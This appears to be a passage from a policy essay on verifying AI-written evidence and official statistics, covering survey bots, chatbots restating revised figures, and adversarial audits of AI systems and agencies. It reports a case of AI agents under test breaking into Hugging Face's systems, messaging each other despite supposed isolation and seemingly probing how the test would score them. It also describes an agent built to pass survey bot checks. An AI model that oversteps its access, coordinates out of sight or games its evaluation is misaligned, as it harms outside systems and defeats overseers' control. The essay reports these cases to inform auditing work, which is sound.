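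This makes it easy to run hundreds of tests, and the experts' scenarios can cover users with different languages and levels of education. But an LLM-generated answer is not ground truth as defined at the start unless someone independently confirms that it is correct. For example, a footnote to an employment table might explain that the figures exclude the armed forces. If the LLM that writes the answer key and the chatbot both ignore the footnote, their answers will match and the chatbot will get full marks. The bureau could reduce this risk by having experts write a random share of the answers directly from the tables and checking whether the chatbot scores worse on those.

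### Depending on a few vendors

Statistical offices increasingly rent their computing from the same few companies. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman, 2025), a paper by senior statisticians from several countries, warns that depending more on these companies could threaten impartiality and equal access, but argues that renting the technology is acceptable as long as offices keep to their principles. That may be enough for storage, where files come back unchanged. With an LLM, the vendor also influences the result, and an office that keeps to its principles still can't stop the vendor from changing the model.

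How long a statistical office depends on an LLM vendor varies with how it uses the LLM. Ireland's Central Statistics Office built a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate its programs from SAS, a commercial statistical language, into the free language R. Staff can run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results, and the new programs will keep working after OpenAI retires GPT-4. The office therefore depends on OpenAI only during the translation, whereas an office that sends each month's survey answers to a hosted LLM depends on the vendor for as long as the survey lasts.

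Some offices in the UNECE survey preferred open-source software or ran models on their own machines, partly to protect confidential data. Others lacked the hardware. A general instruction to "avoid vendor lock-in" would therefore be much harder for some countries to follow than for others. A narrower rule might be more realistic. It would require an office to show, before making an LLM part of a regular statistic, that it could produce next month's figure without the LLM's vendor, even if more slowly.

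### The last mile

The public can still get a wrong figure even if an office follows all of these rules. More people now get official statistics from chatbots. In July 2026 the OECD warned that the reference period, a note about a revision or the name of the office can be lost when figures reach people this way. It called this final stage of publication the "last mile".

Suppose a statistical office first reports March unemployment as 4.1%, then revises it to 4.4%, correcting its table and adding a note. A chatbot that picked up the first figure may keep giving 4.1% without mentioning that it was provisional. The OECD cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction. Retracted articles are different from revised statistics, and a chatbot that looks up the current table might do better,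 but the test shows that a chatbot can consistently fail to mention corrections.

The OECD wants statistical offices to publish data in a form that AI systems can interpret reliably, and to monitor how those systems restate it. The first task is mostly within their control. When Australian statisticians prepared some of their own tables for an LLM, they found that variable names, layered headings and reference marks made sense to people but needed converting before the LLM could use them reliably. An office could label each number "provisional" or "revised" in the data itself rather than in a footnote.

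Monitoring what chatbots say about official statistics is harder. An office could ask the main chatbots the same 200 questions every month, with extra questions about recently revised figures, and publish how often they answered correctly. This would be cheap, and the office already knows the right answers. But the questions statisticians choose may not be the ones people ask, and the office can't see private conversations. When a newspaper misquotes a figure, the office can ask for a correction that the same readers may see. The UN principles also give it the right to comment on a chatbot's mistake, but the people who received the wrong answer probably won't hear about it.

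National rules don't cover this stage either. Britain's revised Code includes standards for how public bodies use statistics in public, which would cover a ministry that repeated the chatbot's 4.1% but not the company that runs the chatbot. The office can publish a clearer table and report the error, but only the company can change the chatbot's future answers.

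## Collecting data independently of the systems being judged

Even a carefully documented statistic can be wrong if the claim files behind it are wrong. To check the files, somebody has to collect the facts again from claimants, their employers or their banks.

A second record helps because it can contradict the first. Suppose a claimants' group gathers 200 wrong decisions from March and confirms each one with the employer. The agency looks them up and finds that its reporting system labelled only 50 of them wrong. If those cases are typical, the system catches a quarter of all errors, so the 1,000 it flagged that month imply about 4,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries and *m* entries in common, the estimated total is

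*N* = *n*₁·*n*₂/*m*

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent. If both consisted mainly of obvious mistakes, they might have 100 entries in common, and the estimate would fall to 2,000.

A second LLM that reads the same files only reanalyzes existing data, as does a caseworker who recalculates a claim from the stored payslips. Either may catch a bad label or a wrong sum, but neither can discover a second job that the claimant never mentioned or a person who gave up halfway through the form. Surveys, inspections and physical sensors can reveal such omissions because they collect new data.

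### Argentina's supermarket prices

In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute and fired the people responsible for its consumer price index. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked the official inflation figures published afterward. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software copied prices from the website of the country's largest supermarket. Cavallo combined these prices into an index, which showed average inflation of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% in the official index for the same kinds of goods.

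A contradiction between two records doesn't show which one is wrong, and this supermarket might have been unusual. Cavallo therefore also calculated inflation from online prices in four other countries. He got 3.00% a year in Chile, where the official rate was 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela, where it was 29.38%. Within Argentina, he repeated the comparison with a second supermarket, then with only goods under price controls, and then with a basket of 45 basic foods that copied an official one. Each time, prices rose much faster than the official rate.

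The official rate still rose and fell with the online rate. An index that included only a third of each day's online inflation looked very similar to the official one. Cavallo suspects that officials changed the total, which only a handful of people saw, and left the individual prices alone. If so, an inspector who checked the price collectors' work would have found nothing wrong.

Cavallo began the work as a doctoral student at Harvard and continued it at MIT, so Argentina's government didn't control its budget. He put daily inflation figures online in March 2008, fourteen months after the takeover. Other economists already doubted the official figures by then, but Cavallo (2021) dates the deception from 2007 to 2015, so it continued for about seven years after he began publishing his own.

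The government had tried to find out which shops were in the official sample even before the takeover. In 2011 it threatened fines and prison for economists who published their own estimates, and most stopped. It couldn't interfere with software that read a public website from abroad. The supermarket could have posted false prices, but it would then have had to sell at them. The online index used the official weights for each category of goods, so it wasn't completely independent. But Cavallo's index for the second supermarket used no weights and also showed much higher inflation.

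### Volkswagen's cars on the road

The research that exposed Volkswagen's test-recognizing software began as an attempt to show European legislators that diesel cars sold in the US were cleaner, not as a search for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in tests. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the ICCT gave their team at West Virginia University about $69,000. The team tested three diesel cars with portable equipment on a variety of routes (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014).

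Two of the cars were Volkswagens. In the Californian air regulator's laboratory they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, below the limit of 0.044. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today (2015). The team had also run the portable and laboratory instruments on the same car to make sure that any gap didn't come from the equipment, a check on the method like Cavallo's comparison with Chile.

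The road tests were hard to influence because the software was designed to recognize laboratory tests, and Volkswagen didn't choose the routes or pay the testers. The team tested the cars in spring 2013 and presented its results in March 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers didn't admit to the software until September 2015. An internal inquiry later traced the decision to cheat back more than a decade.

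### Counting the firms that use AI

AI companies' counts of how much customers use their products come from their own records. The US Census Bureau instead asks businesses directly about their AI use, in a survey that covers 1.2 million of them over twelve weeks. An AI company can't raise the survey's result by changing what its software logs or how its model rates conversations.

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", then broadened the question to any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reports that 10% of businesses answered yes in September and 17.3% answered yes to the new wording in November. Treating the two figures as one series would make adoption appear to rise by almost three-quarters in two months.

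Dividing the new figures by 1.7 wouldn't repair the series, because the jump varied by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, or 47%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, or 159%. These figures imply that professional firms went from almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely. A manufacturer that used a chatbot for its accounts could now count itself as an AI user.

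Allen compares this survey with two others from late 2025:

| What the survey measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| Share of workers who use generative AI for work (survey of individuals) | 41% |
| Share of the labour force at firms that use AI (survey of executives) | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the difference probably comes from what the surveys count and whom they sample, since large firms are few but employ most people. That can't be the whole explanation, because weighting firms by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, according to the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The wording of the questions and executives' wish to appear up to date may account for much of the remaining gap to 78%.

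Although the bureau is independent of AI companies, it still has to decide what counts as "using AI". An independent surveyor of the benefits agency would face the same problem in deciding whether a correct payment that arrives two months late counts as an error. Changing the definition is legitimate if the surveyor asks both the old and new versions of the question for a while, so that readers can tell real changes from those caused by the new wording.

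### Fewer answers, and answers from machines

Surveys also depend on people's willingness to reply. Gerard describes an American event on AI in federal statistics where speakers said that surveys had become harder to conduct and the answers worse. Allen's figures suggest that about one in ten businesses replies to the Census Bureau's survey, or some 20,000 from each group of 200,000. A low response rate does little harm if those who reply resemble those who don't. But if 12% of firms that use AI replied and 9% of firms that don't, the survey would show an adoption rate of about 23% when the true rate was 18%.

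A newer problem for online surveys is that AI can pose as a human respondent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that does this. For each survey it is given an age, income, education and home state, and it remembers its earlier answers. It types one key at a time and makes plausible mistakes. In 6,000 trials of standard questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, it passed 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and LLMs to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also matched its knowledge to its assigned education, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school.

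Westwood's study shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many agents are answering surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also criticize Westwood for withholding the code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

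Prolific then paid for its own study. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies seemed to come from a machine, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers blamed old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detection tool.

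Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they first tried their tests on 211 people they had met in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent and human participants online otherwise behaved like those tested in person, agents would make up about 4% of participants on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are rough because a person at home may also fail by pasting in text. The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the in-person rate, so this study, like Prolific's, indicates that the platform matters a great deal.

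Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them. They never detected the finished agent, but it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. They conclude that such agents are too expensive to make money from surveys. This is less reassuring if someone wants a particular result rather than the payment. A supplier with a large contract at stake could add 200 false respondents for about $1,250, if it knew the tests and could get the agents onto the platform.

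People who paste in a chatbot's answers are a separate problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some will have had innocent reasons, but if many of them submit what an LLM suggests, the survey partly measures the LLM. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently without ever having used it.

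An institution that can't afford a survey may turn to administrative records, such as tax files and medical notes. These used to be a fairly separate source because other people had written them. If one LLM summarizes a doctor's appointment and another uses the summary to decide a disability claim, a detail the first leaves out may be missing from both the medical record and the decision. At the event Gerard describes, the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić discussed using LLMs to simulate survey respondents and asked how an agency could tell whether the simulated answers contain information or only noise. Simulated answers may help staff test a questionnaire, but they can't contradict an AI-written report with facts that no model has been given.

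### The dismissal of the US labour-statistics chief

Governments can also put pressure on the people who collect the data. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its estimates for May and June by 258,000. The same day, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer (Lichtenberg, 2025). He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence.

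CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* explains that the bureau routinely revises its estimates as more survey answers arrive, though these revisions were unusually large. The commissioner doesn't produce the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Firing her therefore couldn't have made any figure more accurate, but it could warn her successors against publishing unwelcome ones. Her fixed four-year term, then in its second year, hadn't protected her.

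A career economist ran the bureau in the meantime. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau in 2015, as the next commissioner. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 that August, a year after the dismissal (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). His background may reassure people who feared a political appointee.

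Argentina's government replaced the people who calculated inflation, while in the US the Bureau of Labor Statistics' staff kept producing the figures under an interim head. The economist Heidi Shierholz thinks whistleblowers at the bureau would expose any meddling. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, she suggests that losing funding and public trust might do more damage in the long run. A government can damage statistics by cutting a survey's budget without falsifying any numbers, which leaves whistleblowers with no false figures to expose.

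### When a small sample is enough

Independent collection can be cheap. Cavallo put the cost of collecting prices online at a "tiny fraction" of the cost of traditional collection, and Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring inflation in Argentina*, claim that a later index cost one thousandth as much as traditional collection. The $69,000 road tests led to a case for which Carder and colleagues cite estimates of up to $46 billion in fines. But these are famous successes, and there is no count of the cheap checks that found nothing.

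Three cars were enough because the gap was so large that even a 50% measurement error wouldn't have mattered, and because the cause was software, which behaves much the same in every car of a model. But three cars couldn't have established the average emissions of all American diesels. At the benefits agency, the deciding system likewise applies the same faulty rule to everyone with two paydays in a month, so interviews with a few such people could expose it. Measuring the overall error rate, or finding rare errors, takes the much larger samples described earlier.

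Protecting a small survey from interference matters more than adding a few hundred cases. An agency head who can cancel the survey after a bad result may not need to falsify it. A protected survey would have several years' funding in advance, staff she can't dismiss, a fixed publication date and a sample she can't identify. McEntarfer's dismissal shows that formal protections can fail, so it is safer to have a second collector, such as a university or a charity, with a different source of money.

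### A survey of claimants

The agency could pay an outside body, such as a university, to interview claimants. Every quarter, the university would draw 600 claims at random, including withdrawn ones. Interviewers would phone or visit the claimants and ask how often their employer pays them, who lives with them and whether they have other income. They would also look at payslips and bank statements. Caseworkers from outside the agency would then apply the rules to these facts without seeing the file or the original decision. No LLM would choose the sample, conduct or summarize the interviews, or code the answers. The university would compare the caseworkers' decisions with the deciding system's only at the end.

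At three hours per claim and $40 an hour, this would cost $72,000 a quarter, about as much as the Volkswagen tests.

The survey's greatest weakness would be that some people don't answer. Suppose the true error rate is 3%, and 60% of people with correct decisions take part but only 40% of those with wrong ones, because some have lost a phone or a home. The survey would then show an error rate of about 2%. In one quarter it would find only about seven errors, too few to refute the reported 1%. Over a year it would find about 29 errors among 1,425 participants, compared with about 14 if the true rate were 1%.

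To correct the remaining bias, interviewers could pick a third of the missing people at random, about 80 each quarter, and keep visiting until they had reached nearly all of them. Counting each person they reached three times would bring the estimate back to about 3%.

The university would have to promise that no answer could affect anyone's payments, or people the agency had overpaid would refuse to take part. The agency's list would also omit anyone who never submitted a claim. The national statistical office could reach some of them by asking in a general household survey whether people had tried to claim and given up.

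The system that decides claims could still influence the answers through its letters. If an interviewer asked the cleaner whether the agency had decided her claim correctly, she might repeat the letter's explanation that she earns too much. The interviewer should instead ask for the dates on which her employer paid her.

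## Auditors with a reason to find errors

The university in that survey would ask every claimant the same questions and earn the same fee however many errors it found, so it would have no particular reason to follow up a suspicion. An adversarial audit gives the auditor that reason. It has to meet four conditions: the auditor can see the records, chooses what to examine, doesn't depend on the audited party for pay, and gains from finding errors.

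Suppose parliament hired a small team of welfare lawyers to audit the benefits agency, gave them access to every file and paid them a bonus for each fault a tribunal confirmed. If one of them wondered how the system that decides claims handled people with two paydays in a month, she could pull fifty of those people's files the same afternoon.

Most people who check AI-written evidence meet only some of the conditions. GPTZero chose to examine KPMG's citations and gained from exposing them, but it couldn't see how KPMG had produced the report. The supplier of the system that makes the decisions can see every log but may lose its bonus if it finds errors. The cleaner would gain from finding the error in her claim, but she can't see how the system read her payslips.

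### Gujarat's pollution audits

The best evidence that auditors' incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

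The system's written rules were strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

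Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the rest, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
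- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

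Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The old system's auditors reported 93% of these plants within the limit, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, 59% of readings were over the limit. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who didn't want to pay for measurements could write down a number slightly below the limit, whatever the plant emitted.

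The regression results of Duflo and colleagues give approximate figures for all pollutants together:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

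Someone who saw only the auditors' reports would have concluded the opposite, because the share of readings within the limit was much lower under the new system. Likewise, if the benefits agency replaced its reporting system with a stricter auditor, the published error rate would probably rise even if decisions were improving. Managers should announce in advance that they expect this increase, or they may be tempted to return to the old reports.

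More accurate reports would have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them. The regulator punished plants when it had evidence against them, and kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants at least once.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each one. The backchecks that showed the 80% fall took place near the end of the second year, when all four changes were in force. The researchers also present some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't rest on random assignment.

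The researchers expected the changes to depend on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from secretly paying an auditor. Backchecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, because plants would still decide whom to hire. Auditors assigned at random might still invent measurements if their fee didn't cover the cost of taking them. This reasoning is plausible and supports copying the whole package, but it doesn't prove that every part is necessary.

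In the experiment's second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly, so the new system's effect cannot be explained by its attracting more honest auditors alone. Certifying competent auditors, which Gujarat already did, was therefore not enough to ensure honest reports.

The new system was only partly adversarial. Auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants and arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day. The bonus also rewarded accuracy rather than the discovery of violations. This may improve on the fourth condition, because an auditor who invented violations would, in principle, lose money too.

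Nearly all the plants made textiles, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two auditors could honestly disagree about whether an AI company manages its risks well.

### AI audit laws and pledges

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits don't have to start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

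A version of the bill from before the governor signed it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audits would work. They apply to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as plants did under Gujarat's old system:

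| Condition | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Visits on agreed dates | Visits on agreed dates, with unannounced backchecks | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may ban copying and notes |
| Choice of what to examine | Fixed list of pollutants | Fixed list of pollutants | Compliance with the developer's duties under the bill |
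| Pay independent of the audited party | No | Yes | No, though the fee can't depend on the result |
| Gain from finding errors | No, it could cost future work | Reward for accuracy in the second year | None |

The rule on fees stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 in profit from each audit and expects a 90% chance of being rehired after a mild report but 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs it $200,000 in expected profit from next year's audit alone. Assigning auditors to developers at random would remove this cost.

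The auditor's task is also narrow. A developer must follow a safety framework that it writes itself, and the auditor only checks whether it has done so, not whether the framework is good. But the same part of the bill bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A determined auditor could therefore ask to see the measurements behind a safety claim, including any that the developer's own models produced.

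Two California bills introduced in 2025 contain related ideas. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. If developers can choose among several certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business, as in Gujarat. And a register can help identify bad auditors only if someone rechecks their work.

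Voluntary arrangements depend even more on the audited company. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could drop an auditor it disliked without breaking any law.

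Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see far more than evaluators who visit once a year, and might notice something worth investigating that nobody had thought to show them. But the company may still control what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's November assessment.

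An investigation that METR published in August shows why access to a company's records is worth demanding, since a summary of test results would not have revealed what METR found. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face could study the damage to its own systems, but the agents' messages to each other were in OpenAI's records. With access to those, METR established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

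### Contracts that forbid testing

A customer can lose the right to test an AI system by signing a standard licence. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered its AI platform to a prominent law school with experts in AI governance. The licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed after last-minute negotiations, perhaps because it was only boilerplate, but a buyer who hadn't read the licence closely would have agreed to it.

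US federal agencies have more protection. According to Ho and colleagues, guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to monitor the AI systems they use and to make sure contracts don't prevent this. For high-impact systems, a reviewer who wasn't involved must also look for gaps in the agency's assessment. But the reviewer works for the same agency, so a critical review may annoy their superiors. Ho and colleagues consider independence and funding the main institutional obstacles to useful evaluation.

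The benefits agency could require in its contract with the supplier that any auditor appointed by parliament be allowed to rerun old claims, submit invented ones, read the logs and publish the results. The agency should secure these rights before it signs, because a supplier has little reason to agree once the agency depends on its system.

### A lawyer checks seven citations

A lawsuit can work as an adversarial audit. On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Among other things, programmes had to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. The announcements cited seven articles.

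Three weeks later, two counties and two non-profit organisations sued and, in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), asked the court to block the new conditions. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked for the articles and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be "completely made up", and three resembled articles from different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support the department's claims. For example, the department had cited a study of infections among adults with several partners as evidence about adolescents' decisions.

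Judge Christopher Cooper's *Memorandum Opinion* of 19 August (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes studies that "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and calls this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The remark compares the citations with those that AI systems invent, but it isn't a finding that AI wrote them. Crosscheck goes further than the opinion by writing that the judge "found" the department had built its policy on citations that do not exist.

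Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the new policy until a final ruling but did not restore grants the department had already ended. The citations were one of his reasons. He also thought several conditions were too vague to follow, and that the department had not explained why every programme should teach abstinence when the evidence before him suggested this was ineffective. The case was still under way in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law (2026).

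The ruling came eight weeks after the announcements, whereas KPMG's report stayed online for more than seven months. The plaintiffs stood to lose grants, so they had a strong reason to look up seven articles that most readers would have skipped. They could also choose which part of the policy to challenge, and the department did not control their lawyers' pay.

A lawsuit also gives the accused a reason to find mistakes in the accusation. The department could have embarrassed Talmor by producing the missing articles. Cooper described the plaintiffs' evidence as uncontroverted, though the government had argued that it could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice. An outside auditor should likewise give the benefits agency a few weeks to answer before publishing.

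US courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made a decision. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested a milder reading of the conditions, and Cooper refused to rely on it because it came from the lawyer, not the department. By the same rule, an agency could not deny a claim, wait for a lawsuit and then have an LLM write a better explanation.

But a lawsuit needs someone with enough at stake to pay for it. The department's opponents were two local governments and two established organisations. The cleaner may have lost only a few hundred dollars, and believes the refusal was correct. Courts decide whether a policy is lawful, not how often a system makes mistakes, so even a successful lawsuit might not reveal whether the agency's true error rate is 1% or 4%.

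### Paying for errors

An error bounty is a reward for anyone who reports an error that is then confirmed. Software companies already pay outsiders who report security faults. The benefits agency could let outsiders send invented claims to a copy of the system that decides claims, so that strangers wouldn't see real payslips. Someone might submit two invented payslips from the same month, receive a refusal and report it as an error. A caseworker would check the refusal against the rules and approve the reward if the refusal was wrong.

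A bounty attracts people who have an idea where to look. Suppose the reward is $200 and checking each claim takes an hour and costs $40. If 3% of claims are wrong, finding one error by checking at random costs about $1,300, so nobody will do it. But if someone suspects the claims with double payslips, and half of those are wrong, finding an error costs about $80. The number of rewards is therefore a poor guide to the overall error rate, which the agency still has to estimate from a random sample.

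The agency should pay once for each fault, or the finder could submit the same double payslip 500 times. It should also exclude the supplier's staff, who might leave a fault in place for a friend to report. A flood of weak reports could use up the caseworkers' time, but a small deposit would discourage this. If a confirmed error earns *B* and a mistaken report costs *C*, reporting pays on average only when the chance of being right is greater than

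*C* / (*B* + *C*)

With a reward of $200 and a deposit of $50, people should report errors they think are at least 20% likely to be real. A deposit of $200 would raise the threshold to 50%. That would save time, but it would discourage people from reporting important errors they are unsure about.

A supplier might also offer the finder more than $200 to stay silent. This works best when only one person knows about the fault. If anyone can test the system, the supplier may have to pay each later finder too. The backchecks in Gujarat also made bribery more expensive, because an auditor who risked exposure would want a larger bribe.

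### AI systems as auditors

An LLM doesn't need a bonus to look for errors, but the people who run it still need a reason to want errors found. If a claimants' group ran the LLM, it could read all 100,000 files and list the most suspicious decisions. People would then check each one, so the LLM's false alarms would take time to check but wouldn't lead to anyone being wrongly accused.

This could make finding errors much faster. In the April example, 3,000 of the 99,000 decisions that the reporting system had labelled right were wrong. Caseworkers who checked the 99,000 at random would need about 33 hours to find one error. Suppose an auditing LLM flags 2,000 of these decisions and 600 are really wrong. Checking all 2,000 would take a little over three hours per error found. The LLM would still have missed 2,400 errors, so a short list from it doesn't mean that there are few errors.

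An LLM's instructions also affect what it reports. Bertran and colleagues found that LLM agents endorsed a hypothesis more often when encouraged to look for support, so an LLM told to find errors may also describe correct decisions as errors. These false alarms are a smaller problem than overlooked errors if an auditor confirms every reported case, because the auditor will see them.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

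Good audits cost more than bad ones. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants reported paying under the old system, and the backchecks cost extra. But the old fee paid for reports that the regulator didn't use. The cost seems manageable for AI developers, since even a $1 million audit would be only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois bill covers. A small charity that uses an AI system to allocate food parcels couldn't afford that, and might do better to share an auditor with others or test a few dozen cases itself.

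Secrecy is a more serious objection, because records can contain trade secrets, private conversations or instructions for dangerous weapons. The Illinois bill lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, stop them from taking notes and redact the published report. The developer must describe what it has redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. But an auditor's work is hard to check without notes. Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could return to the same chimney. For AI audits, the developer would have to preserve the records the auditor saw, so another auditor could examine a random share of them under the same security rules.

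Auditors can also grow close to the companies they audit, even without bribes. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Assigning auditors at random and changing them regularly would weaken such ties. But whoever keeps the list of approved auditors could also come under the companies' influence and admit only friendly firms. Ways of exposing errors that don't depend on the list, such as lawsuits or bounties, would then be more valuable.

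Finally, an auditor may run the audited firm's own model. The auditor's errors are then likely to overlap with the firm's, and if the model runs on the firm's servers, the firm might also see which files the auditor is asking about. In the Gujarat experiment, the backcheckers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so they could expose invented readings but not a fault in the shared method. Similarly, an auditor using the supplier's model could discover that the supplier had left 2,000 refusals out of its report, but would probably accept the cleaner's refusal for the same reason the supplier's system did.
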